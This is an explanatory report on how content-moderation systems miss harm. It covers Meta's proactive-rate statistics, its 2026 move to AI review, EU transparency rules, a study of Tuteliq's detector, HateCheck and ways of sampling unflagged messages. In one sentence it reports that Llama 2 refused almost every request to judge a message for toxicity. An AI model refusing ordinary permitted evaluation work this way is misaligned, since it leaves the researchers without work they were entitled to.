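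### How a 97% detection rate can coexist with 5% recall

For years, Meta publicised its proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rate rose from 23.6% when Meta began reporting it to over 97% in 2021. The rate excludes posts that Meta never acted on, so 97% does not mean that the systems found 97% of hate speech.

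In a hypothetical set of 10,000 hateful posts, the systems find and remove 485, moderators remove 15 more after user reports, and the other 9,500 stay up. The proactive rate is 485 out of 500, or 97%, while recall is 5%. If the moderators stopped acting on reports, the proactive rate would rise to 100% and 15 more hateful posts would stay up.

Something similar may have happened at Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, based on internal documents, which found that the company had cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the automated systems look more successful in Facebook's public statistics. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the rate also rose for several kinds of violation in 2023 because Meta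 stopped counting the comments under a reported post as reported.

The documents became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. They contained several estimates of how much hate speech the company removed:

- In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules.
- In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5% of views. For violence and incitement, it estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the violating content.
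- A third document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5% of all hate speech posted there, and called even this optimistic.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted the last of these estimates with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech "it finds". Both figures could be right, because the 94% covers only the hate speech Facebook finds. The three estimates are not directly comparable, because two are based on views and one on posts. A hateful post that millions of people see has a large effect on an estimate based on views but hardly any on one based on posts.

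Rosen, the Meta executive responsible for this work, acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He said removals were also an incomplete measure, because Facebook showed posts to fewer people when its systems were not confident enough to delete them. That is a fair objection to judging the whole system by the 5%. But a less visible post can still hurt the people who see it, and the Journal reported that the accounts that posted such material went unpunished.

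The 2019 estimate also suggests that lower thresholds may not have helped much. The engineer thought it would be very difficult to remove more than 10% to 20% of hate speech in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. Facebook could have lowered its thresholds at any time, so his pessimism suggests that much of the hate speech it missed scored no higher than harmless posts. If so, the classifier was making these ranking misses long before Meta raised the threshold. Meta's current language models are far better than its 2019 systems, so his estimate is weak evidence of what they could find.

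### What prevalence counts

Prevalence is a better measure of misses because it is based on what people saw. Meta takes a sample of views and has the content labelled, whether or not its systems flagged it. In 2021, it put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. At that rate, someone who views 300 posts a day would see hate speech about once a week.

Prevalence figures are not enough to calculate recall, however. Prevalence measures views of content that is still up, while removal figures count pieces of content, some of which nobody saw. Prevalence can also fall because Meta shows people more harmless content.

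When content is this rare, random error can be larger than the change being measured. A sample of 100,000 views would contain about 65 views of bullying at a prevalence of 0.065% and 75 at 0.075%. Chance alone could easily change either count by 16, so Meta would need a much larger sample to be confident of an increase as small as the one it reported in early 2025.

The result also depends on how well the people labelling the sample recognise harm. If they recognise only 60% of violations and never label a harmless post as a violation, a true prevalence of 0.10% appears as 0.06%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a reported rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers. The violations had presumably been there before, but the labellers had missed them too.

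In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta explains that it limits its bullying figure to cases where reviewers can recognise a violation without a deeper understanding of its context or meaning. A classmate's private joke that humiliates its target would probably not count. A classifier is also most likely to score such cases too low, so the figure undercounts the violations that automated systems miss.

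### Replacing reviewers with AI in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for content review. It promised to deploy only systems that had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the most important decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In one early test, AI found twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

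By June, Meta said AI was doing half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the work for certain content formats by the end of the year. The plan also covers advertisements, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which summarises the Financial Times report.

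In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the transition had been a mess, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said that AI systems misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees were unnamed, and their statements do not include error rates.

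Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more actual violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and human reviewers had made 90 correct removals and 10 wrong ones, the AI would have made 99 correct removals and about nine wrong ones. Changing the threshold alone could not improve both figures.

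The AI could have found 10% more violations than people did and still missed most of them. If people had found 40 of every 100 violations, the AI would have found 44 and missed 56. If people had found only five, it would have missed more than 94. The statement quoted by Dupré also doesn't explain how Meta identified the "actual violations". If Meta counted only violations that a person or the AI had noticed, the test left out any that both overlooked.

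Averages can also hide the failures that the employees described. If mistakes fell by 25% in languages that used to account for nine tenths of them and nearly doubled in all the others, the total would still fall by about 13%. Meta's new systems handle languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, but a system that can process a language may still moderate it poorly. The two percentages also don't distinguish a missed threat from a missed insult, or measure how quickly someone can reverse a wrongful removal.

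Some misses could become harder to find because AI also filters what people review. In 2025, Meta was already using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that they broke no rule. Every error at this stage is a missed violation, and the reviewer who might have noticed it never sees the post.

Prevalence sampling could still reveal such errors, but Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI for that measurement too, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same kinds of harm as the AI that moderates posts, a missed post will also count as harmless in the sample. Researchers faced a similar problem when they used Perspective API both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. Meta could check for shared errors by having people label part of the sample without seeing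 the AI's labels.

### What European law requires platforms to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy of their automated systems, according to the European Commission. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which has a section on the use of automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy". Platforms published the first reports in this format in 2026, covering the second half of 2025.

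Platforms must also submit a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict a user's content or account. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million such statements from eight large platforms for those six months. The statements can't directly show harmful content that a platform missed, because platforms submit them only when they take action.

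The template does capture a few misses. The European Commission asks platforms for the number of decisions they reversed after complaints, and also for the number of new restrictions they imposed as a result of complaints. The second number would presumably include a threatening post that a platform first left up and then removed after a complaint. But it leaves out misses that nobody complained about and those that the platform didn't correct after a complaint.

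An accuracy figure could cover the posts a platform's systems left alone if the platform calculated it from a random sample of all posts. The platform would still have to publish recall, because when harmful posts are rare, accuracy can be high even if the systems miss most of them. A figure based only on how many removals survive an appeal would not count any of the harmful posts that the systems missed.

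Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in the data from all eight platforms, and some platforms gave contradictory information in their reports and in the database. The summary of their findings does not mention miss rates, so it is unclear whether any of the 2026 reports included them. The highlights of Meta's report for the first half of 2026 include its precision and several prevalence figures, but not the share of violations that its systems caught.

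## A child-safety service whose scores were right and whose actions missed harm

Meta builds its own moderation systems, but many smaller platforms buy theirs. Tuteliq, a Swedish company, sells Tuteliq Detect, which looks for fraud, bullying and other harm in messages. Its intended customers include youth apps, gaming studios and sports federations, according to *New partnership aims to boost early detection of online grooming* from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material.

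Tuzhykov (2026), published in *SITO* in October, measured how often the service misses harm and how often it flags harmless messages. The gambling category provides an unusually clear example of an action-rule miss. The service scored every harmful English message in that category above every harmless one, but recommended no action on one harmful message in seven.

Tuteliq engaged ImproveIT Solutions to commission the study, and ImproveIT paid for it. Tuteliq provided free access and could correct factual errors in the manuscript, but had no say over the conclusions. Several of the results are awkward for Tuteliq, which is mildly reassuring. But outsiders can't check them message by message because Tuteliq treats the service's responses as confidential.

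### Whose messages count as harmful

The test has 2,332 cases, of which 1,410 are in English and the rest in Ukrainian or a mixture of Ukrainian with Russian or English. Language models wrote all of them. The cases cover six categories:

- payment fraud, in which a victim is tricked into sending money
- recruitment of money mules, who let criminals move money through their bank accounts
- social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access
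- romance scams
- gambling harm
- bullying

Tuzhykov labelled a case harmful if a moderator should be alerted to it, which depends on who is speaking. In 814 of the 1,179 harmful cases, the speaker is the perpetrator. In another 258, a victim describes something that is still happening, and in 107, a third party reports a specific ongoing incident. A frightened message from a victim therefore counts as harmful, although the message itself hurts nobody. If the victim describes a scam that is over, the case counts as harmless because nobody needs to step in.

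Most of the 1,153 harmless cases resemble harmful ones. In 624, someone writes about the same topic as a harmful case but for a legitimate reason, such as a bank warning its customers or friends making a small bet. Another 171 are minimal edits of specific harmful cases. They keep the sender, the opening and most of the words, but remove the request for money or codes, the pressure and the secrecy. The remaining cases are educational texts, accounts of past incidents and 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects.

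A separate language model judged every case without access to its label. It classified 38 of the first 71 minimal edits by Google's Gemini as still containing the harmful element, compared with 4 of 90 by Anthropic's Claude. Tuzhykov had those cases rewritten, reviewed every case where the judge's verdict was uncertain or differed from the label, and removed 68 cases from the test.

The judge agreed with 96.7% of the final labels, but this figure is inflated because the review had already removed some of the disagreements. Tuzhykov was the only human reviewer, so the labels don't show whether 20 raters would agree, though nearly all of them would presumably judge a stranger's request for someone's bank codes harmful.

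### The English results

The service gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and a recommended action. Tuteliq's developer documentation lists five actions, from weakest to strongest: none, monitor, flag for review, block and immediate intervention. Tuzhykov counted a case as flagged only if the service recommended that someone act on it, so "monitor", which only records the message, did not count. Each category had between 234 and 237 English cases, about half of them harmful.

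| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC-AUC of the risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 0.959 |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 0.997 |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 0.952 |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 0.985 |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 0.960 |

Overall, the service missed about one in nine harmful English cases and wrongly flagged nine of roughly 700 harmless ones. The second result is good, given that the harmless cases were designed to cause false flags.

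Some of the missed payment fraud may have been outside the detector's scope. Tuzhykov used the "app-fraud" detector to test for authorised push-payment (APP) fraud. But Tuteliq's documentation describes it as a detector for fake investment platforms, phishing apps, subscription traps and malicious links. Someone who talks a pensioner into an ordinary bank transfer might use none of these.

Recall may also be lower on messages that people write. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all the cases, and the service caught 93.6% of Claude's harmful cases and 89.5% of Gemini's. Tuzhykov also set aside a small English control group written by Qwen, an Alibaba model family that wasn't used to generate the main cases. The service caught only 19 of the 28 harmful cases in that group (67.9%).

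With only 28 cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 82%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the service caught 89.5% of such messages, it would catch 19 or fewer out of 28 only about 0.2% of the time, assuming the cases are independent. Qwen may write subtler scams. A planned set of human-written cases would have helped settle this, but Tuzhykov ran out of time to produce it.

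The service did no worse in Ukrainian than in English, unlike the guard models that performed poorly in Southeast Asian languages. Of 238 cases tested in English and in Ukrainian translation, it got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian.

### How a perfect ranking can miss one case in seven

The gambling test had 118 harmful and 118 harmless English cases. The service recommended action on 101 harmful cases and no harmless ones, and missed the other 17 harmful cases (14.4%). Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, was 1.000.

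A smaller, invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Message | Label | Risk score | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is borrowing from a loan shark to win back his losses | Harmful | 0.9 | Immediate intervention |
| A woman hides her betting debts from her family | Harmful | 0.7 | Flag for review |
| A student says he keeps betting after promising himself to stop | Harmful | 0.4 | Monitor |
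| Two friends bet a pizza on a football match | Harmless | 0.2 | None |
| A charity lists the warning signs of addiction | Harmless | 0.1 | None |

The ROC-AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one harmful and one harmless message, in which the harmful message scores higher. The three harmful and two harmless messages make six pairs. The harmful message scores higher in all six, even in the closest pair, where the student's message scores 0.4 and the pizza bet scores 0.2, so the ROC-AUC is 6/6, or 1.

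Recall here depends on the last column, not the scores. A moderator sees the first two messages but not the student's, so recall is two thirds. A threshold of 0.3 on the risk score would have caught all three harmful messages without a false flag, but the service's recommendations do not follow it.

If the rule sent only "immediate intervention" messages to a moderator, recall would fall to one third. If it sent every message, recall and the false-positive rate would both be 100%. The ROC-AUC would be 1 in both cases because it depends only on the labels and the scores, not on the recommended action.

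The real test had 118 × 118, or 13,924, pairs. Each category's ROC-AUC was also a poor guide to the service's decisions. Payment fraud, romance scams and gambling harm had ROC-AUCs of 0.959, 0.985 and 1.000, but in all three the service caught about 85% of the harmful cases and flagged no harmless ones. Money-mule recruitment had a slightly lower ROC-AUC than gambling harm but less than half its miss rate.

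A system can rank messages perfectly and still make many bad decisions. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) calculates the expected loss when someone flags a randomly chosen share of cases. The loss falls linearly as ROC-AUC rises, from 3/4 for the worst possible ranker to 1/4 for a perfect one. The perfect ranker still has a loss because the chosen share is usually wrong. If half the messages are harmful and the system flags the top 20%, it misses most of the harmful ones even with a perfect ranking. Tuteliq doesn't choose its rule at random, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but the loss that remains despite good ranking has the same cause.

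Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, found a more extreme gap in a different field, checking whether machine-written text is faithful to its source. Opitz took 11 existing scoring methods, set each method's threshold using some datasets, and measured its accuracy on another. On one collection of summaries, a method with a ROC-AUC of 0.76 was right only 18% of the time. Another method had the same accuracy, probably because both thresholds gave every summary the same label, which was wrong for most of them.

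ROC-AUC is still a useful measure of how well a model ranks messages. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) argues that measuring a model across all thresholds is a different goal from finding the best decision point. A supplier can use the ranking to check whether its model can recognise gambling harm, but a customer who wants to know how many harmful messages will reach a moderator needs recall under the current rule.

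A supplier can easily test a service's risk scores and overlook the actions it recommends. *TUT-100*, Tuteliq's benchmark for grooming (in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them), applies a cutoff to the risk score and reports ROC-AUC. It also includes a more detailed test of which tactics the service recognises. None of these measures uses the recommended action, so a perfect result would not show whether a moderator would have been alerted.

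### What would have caught the 17 cases

The published results don't show how the service produces its recommendation, so it's unclear how to fix the gambling misses. If the service applies a cutoff to the risk score, the cutoff was too high for gambling, and a lower one would have caught all 17. They would then also be threshold misses. But the service returns separate values for severity and confidence, and if its recommendation depends on those too, lowering the risk-score cutoff might not catch any of them.

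A customer could bypass the recommended action by using a setting, described in Tuteliq's documentation, for the minimum risk score at which to flag a message. The documentation's example uses 0.5 for bullying, which would still miss the student in the invented table. A platform would need its own labelled messages to choose the number, and in ordinary chat it might not find a clean gap between the scores of harmful and harmless messages. The documentation's main advice is to act on the recommended action, so customers who follow it would not look for such a gap.

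It is also possible that the service gave the 17 messages the response its designers intended. One kind of gambling harm in the test is loss of control, and the service caught only 75% of those cases across all languages. Someone who admits to betting too much is not attacking anyone, so a designer might consider "monitor" a reasonable response. But if nobody on a platform reads the monitored messages, the person gets no help.

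### Reports from bystanders

The largest gap in the study was between types of speaker. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of perpetrators' messages, 89.9% of victims' accounts of ongoing harm and 63.6% of third-party reports. Third-party reports made up 9% of the harmful cases but 37% of the misses (39 of 105). A platform that thinks such reports belong in a separate complaints system could exclude them from the calculation, which would raise overall recall from 91% to 94%.

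Tuzhykov gives no ROC-AUC for each type of speaker, so these misses can't be traced to the action rule as the gambling misses can. The scores themselves may have been too low. A girl's report that classmates are mocking her friend in a group chat may differ only in verb tense from an account of bullying that ended last year. The service flagged none of the 126 accounts of past incidents and none of the 133 educational texts. A model that had learned to give descriptions of harm low scores would do very well on both groups but badly on bystanders' reports. If that is the cause, these are ranking misses, and a lower threshold would start to flag the past incidents too.

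Customers can tell the service what setting a conversation comes from, such as a group chat, a dating app or a helpline. The main test declared no setting, so Tuzhykov made one exploratory run that declared one for most cases. Recall was 94.3%, compared with 90.5% in the last of the three main runs, and the service wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless cases, compared with 1.6%.

The declared settings probably did not cause the rise in recall. Tuteliq had released a new version between the runs, and recall rose even more, from 90.0% to 97.3%, on the 443 cases that still had no setting. On the 144 helpline cases, recall fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. Seven harmful cases lost their flag, four of them third-party reports, and one gained a flag. This matches Tuteliq's guidance that a setting can make a response less urgent but never adds a flag. Lower urgency makes sense if a counsellor is already in the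 conversation, but it is a poor choice for a platform that relies on the service to pass on third-party reports. Tuzhykov did not test the service's settings for reports of harm, such as those sent to a fraud desk or a moderator.

Tuteliq kept the same model in the new version and changed only the software that prepares the model's input and turns its output into a response. Several points of recall therefore seem to have depended on that software, although the comparison does not show whether the change to input handling or to output handling was responsible.

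### From no false flags to one correct flag in five

On the gambling test, every flag was correct, so precision was 100%. But half of the test cases were harmful, and a test with only 118 harmless cases can easily miss a small false-positive rate. If the true rate were 3.2%, the service would still have about a 2% chance of flagging none of the harmless cases. Tuzhykov therefore used 3.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, as a pessimistic false-positive rate. The lower end of the interval for recall was 78.1%.

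Suppose a platform handles 10,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. At the pessimistic rates, the service catches 78 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 312 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision is 78/390, or 20%. The same calculation gives the rest of the study's row for gambling harm:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages caught | False flags | Pessimistic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
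| 1% | 78 | 312 | 20.0% |
| 5% | 391 | 300 | 56.6% |
| 10% | 781 | 284 | 73.4% |

The true precision is probably higher than these figures, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst at once. Ordinary messages should also cause fewer false flags than text written to resemble harm, except perhaps on a site where people mostly talk about betting. But gambling harm may make up far less than 1% of messages on a general chat service. At 0.1%, the pessimistic precision would be about 2%.

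A platform can narrow this range by testing the service on harmless messages from its own users. If the service flagged none of 10,000, the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate would fall from 3.2% to about 0.04%, and the pessimistic estimate of precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 20% to about 95%. The platform would have to repeat the test whenever Tuteliq updated the service, which happened almost daily during the study. Even without an update, 3.2% of the cases received a different decision in at least one of three identical runs.

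## How to build and use a curated set of missed examples in a safety evaluation

Tuzhykov took the idea of minimal edits partly from earlier work on hate speech. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote thousands of short English sentences to find out which kinds of hate a classifier misses and which harmless sentences it mistakes for hate. A collection like this, written or chosen to test for particular failures, is called a curated set. Three years later, another team built one from real chatbot messages that OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged.

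### HateCheck's paired sentences

Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and read earlier research on classifiers' errors. They then listed 59 abilities that a good classifier should have, such as recognising hate phrased as a question. They kept the 29 that they could test with single English texts whose label was beyond dispute. They left out humour because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

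Eighteen of the 29 tests use hateful sentences, and the other 11 use harmless ones, each made by slightly changing a hateful sentence. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from its hateful partner by one verb. The two sentences form a contrast pair. A classifier that relies on the word "immigrants" will label both the same way and get one of them wrong.

Most of the sentences came from templates with a gap for a group's name, which the researchers filled with each of seven groups. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences, and their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa. On 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team dropped these and every other sentence from the same templates, which left 3,728.

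The researchers then tested two classifiers of their own and two commercial ones, Perspective API (using its identity-attack score and a threshold of 0.5) and SiftNinja. The commercial ones classified these shares correctly:

| Sentences | Correct label | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to get rid of a group | Hateful | 100% | 2% |
| Implicit hate | Hateful | 85% | 0% |
| Hateful statements reversed by a "no" or "not" | Harmless | 4% | 96% |
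| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Harmless | 16% | 80% |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 54% | 100% |
| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 90% | 9% |
| All harmless sentences | Harmless | 48% | 87% |

A filter that flags everything would get a perfect result on a set made up entirely of harmful texts, so the set needs harmless texts too. Perspective API looks excellent on the hateful sentences alone, but it also flagged nearly every harmless sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja got most of those right, but only because it flagged so little.

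Perspective API scored 85% on implicit hate in HateCheck, which is surprising because it missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences in the 2025 audit. HateCheck's implicit sentences are short, fairly blunt and name the group, and the audit may have used a different score. A result on a curated set depends heavily on how the examples are written. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a model lacks that particular weakness.

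Other researchers extended the design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a language model to write the sentences and a second model to filter them. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge each Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese sentence and required all three to agree. Of 16,415 sentences, 13,579 passed this and the other quality checks.

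Quoted hate remained hard to classify for years. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open language models misjudged between 77% and 94% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

The newest models do far better overall. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four language models on HateCheck in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences classified correctly and the share of harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. But Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often.

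The models also explained their verdicts. Hy4 Preview missed 30 sentences only or mainly when they were about women. For 22 of these, its explanation was that the sentence did not target a group or expressed personal dislike, but when the same sentence named another group, its explanation cited protected status. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap between women and other groups. A model's explanation may not be the cause of its verdict, but the difference between the verdicts is clear because only the group's name changed.

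### Messages that OpenAI's service did not flag

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations between the public and 25 chatbots, recorded on the team's website from April to August 2023. The researchers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged something in about 5% of the conversations. When they read a sample, they found many harmful messages that the service had not flagged.

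The researchers picked 110 toxic messages that version 005 of the service had missed, in five categories such as harassment and self-harm, and labelled them by hand. The test also includes 25 harmless messages, but it is unclear from the paper whether these count among the 110. Several systems then predicted which categories each message violated, and the researchers pooled all these predictions to calculate a single F1 score.

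GPT-4 scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.45. OpenAI's next moderation model, version 006, scored 0.36. Llama 2 scored zero because it refused almost every request to judge a message. A small model the team trained on messages the OpenAI service did flag reached 0.65, so obvious examples can teach a model something about less obvious ones.

The test can't support a fair comparison between GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers chose the toxic messages because version 005 of the service had missed them, so its recall would be zero. Version 006 probably shared many of version 005's weaknesses. The researchers didn't choose messages based on GPT-4's mistakes, so the selection didn't lower its score in the same way.

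A random sample from the same website avoids this problem. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled users' opening messages from two weeks in spring 2023 and found that 7.1% of their final set was toxic. Recall was 11.7% for OpenAI's service and 2.7% for Perspective API at a threshold of 0.7. These figures give some indication of how often the services missed toxic messages on that website, which the 110 chosen messages do not.

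Researchers still use the moderation labels that came with the million conversations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses them for 777,453 English conversations and argues that comparisons between chatbots are fair because the same classifier labelled every conversation. But a classifier that misses politely worded harm, as Perspective API did, would still skew those comparisons in favour of polite chatbots.

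### Choosing and labelling examples

Anyone building such a set should write down what counts as harmful before looking for examples, in enough detail to settle difficult cases. For example, the standard behind *AILuminate* (2025), a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows a fictional bank robber to encourage a robbery but doesn't allow the chatbot to encourage one itself.

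Vague or unusual definitions produce apparent misses that are disagreements about what the definition covers. In Wang and Song's test, all four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared mistakes involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to label as hate speech but HateCheck's definition excludes. When several good classifiers disagree with a label, the evaluator should reread the definition before concluding that the classifiers are wrong.

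Candidates can come from user complaints, moderators' notes, interviews or a random sample of unflagged messages. Each source has its own gaps. Complaints, for example, leave out harm the victim never saw. The evaluator should therefore record where each candidate came from.

Several people should then judge the candidates without seeing the scores or knowing that a classifier missed them. Raters who know they are reading a collection of misses will expect harm and tend to find it. Mixing in about as many harmless texts, including a contrast partner for each candidate, makes this less likely. A candidate can count as clearly harmful if it meets the earlier standard of 18 raters out of 20.

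The harmless partners need the same checking, because a careless edit can leave the harm in place. Ng and colleagues also added control cases to one round of labelling to check their annotators' accuracy.

For each example, the evaluator should save the score in every category, the threshold, the action the system took, the classifier's version and the date. In their review of Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often didn't report their thresholds. Each text is also worth scoring several times, since some services return different verdicts on identical runs.

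### Finding what would have caught each miss

The highest threshold that would catch a missed text is the text's own score. The cost of using it is the share of ordinary harmless messages that score at least as high. Here are four invented examples from a news site whose threshold is 0.8:

| Harmful comment | Score | Harmless comments scoring as high | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat phrased as friendly advice | 0.71 | 0.2% | Threshold miss |
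| The advice to count the spoons | 0.04 | 41% | Ranking miss |
| An invitation to a fake investment | 0.01 | 78% | Scope miss |
| An open threat that nobody reported | 0.97 | 0.01% | Action-rule miss |

The evaluator can sort a miss by checking the action rule first, then the classifier's documented scope, and then the false-positive rate needed to catch it. The last check separates threshold misses from ranking misses. The site should decide in advance what false-positive rate it will accept, because people who have just read a shocking example may accept almost any number of false flags.

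Evaluators have to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, because contrast partners are much harder to classify than most messages. In Tuzhykov's test, Tuteliq's service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 minimal edits but none of the 99 everyday messages.

People need to label the high-scoring messages in ordinary traffic, even though 99% of that traffic is harmless. An evaluator who skipped the labelling and treated every message as harmless would be using the share of all messages flagged as the false-positive rate. At a low threshold, this estimate is fairly close. In the million-message example, the classifier flags 6.9% of all messages at a threshold of 0.2, and its false-positive rate is 6%. At 0.8, the estimate is seven times too high, because the classifier flags 0.7% of all messages, most of them harmful, and its false-positive rate is only 0.1%.

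### What the chosen examples can prove

One confirmed miss disproves the claim that a filter catches every threat. A few dozen can reveal a pattern, such as the filter missing threats phrased as advice but catching the same threats phrased as orders.

A pattern in the missed examples may, however, reflect how they were collected. If 40 of 50 missed comments are about women, the filter may be worse at detecting abuse of women, or the people who collected the comments may have looked harder for misogyny. Wang and Song could rule out a collection effect for missed hate because they compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. The same method removed an apparent difference in how often the models flagged harmless sentences about different groups, which arose largely because HateCheck has reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

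A set of missed examples can't show how often a filter misses harm, and it can badly distort a comparison between filters. Suppose filters A and B each catch 80 of 100 harmful texts, and their errors are independent. If an evaluator collects the 20 texts that A missed, A's recall on them is zero, while B catches about 16, or 80%. Collecting B's misses would reverse the result. Even a filter that normally catches half of harmful texts would beat A on A's misses.

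Pooling the misses helps a little. A and B together miss 36 different texts, and each filter catches 16 of them, or 44%. The two now correctly look equally good, but a third filter with the same ability would catch about 80% of the pool and look much better than either. To compare filters, evaluators should choose the texts without using any filter's results.

Random variation can also make a filter seem to improve. A text whose score varies between 0.75 and 0.85 will enter the set if it scores below 0.8 when the set is built. On a later run it may score above 0.8, although nobody has changed the filter. Because every text in the set was a miss when it was collected, chance can only make later results look better than the original ones.

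### Estimating the misses that nobody has noticed

To find out how often a filter misses harm, people have to read messages it did not flag. In the million-message example, a threshold of 0.8 leaves 993,010 messages unflagged. Of these, 4,000 (about 0.4%) are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain about four harmful ones.

Four harmful messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful messages would run from about 0.16% to 1.0%, or between 1,500 and 10,000 misses. Since the filter caught 6,000 harmful messages, its recall could be anywhere from 37% to 80%, where the true figure is 60%. A sample of 10,000 with 40 harmful messages would narrow that range to between 53% and 67%.

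Finding nothing is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share $p$ of the unflagged messages is harmful, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

If 0.3% of the 993,010 unflagged messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful messages. An evaluator who finds none in such a sample therefore can't rule out about 3,000 misses.

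Raters' mistakes matter a lot when harm is this rare. If a rater wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless messages harmful, a sample of 1,000 will produce about five false misses in addition to the four real ones. Other people should reread everything the first rater marks as harmful.

Lawyers use the same method to check document searches. Before a trial, a company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In an elusion test, its lawyers read a random sample of the emails the search did not select. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which the court ruled such a test reasonable and proportional.

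A search can have a low elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those it left behind, and still miss most of the relevant documents. In a patent dispute recorded in FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of those left behind and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes about documents, calculated in July 2023 that this rate implied about 530 relevant documents among 662,502. By that estimate, the search had found fewer than one in ten. Because the estimate rested on only two relevant documents, the actual number missed could have been anywhere from roughly 150 to 2,000.

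A new search term then turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test, although a perfectly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. A safety evaluation needs random sampling to estimate how much is missing and targeted searching to find it, because neither method works well for the other purpose.

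Recall depends on the size of the pile as well as the rate of missed items in it. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The interval for the rate runs from 0.06% to 0.81%, almost as wide as in the moderation example. The estimated recall is still between 83% and 99%, because the search had already found thousands of relevant documents and the pile left behind was only about a tenth as large.

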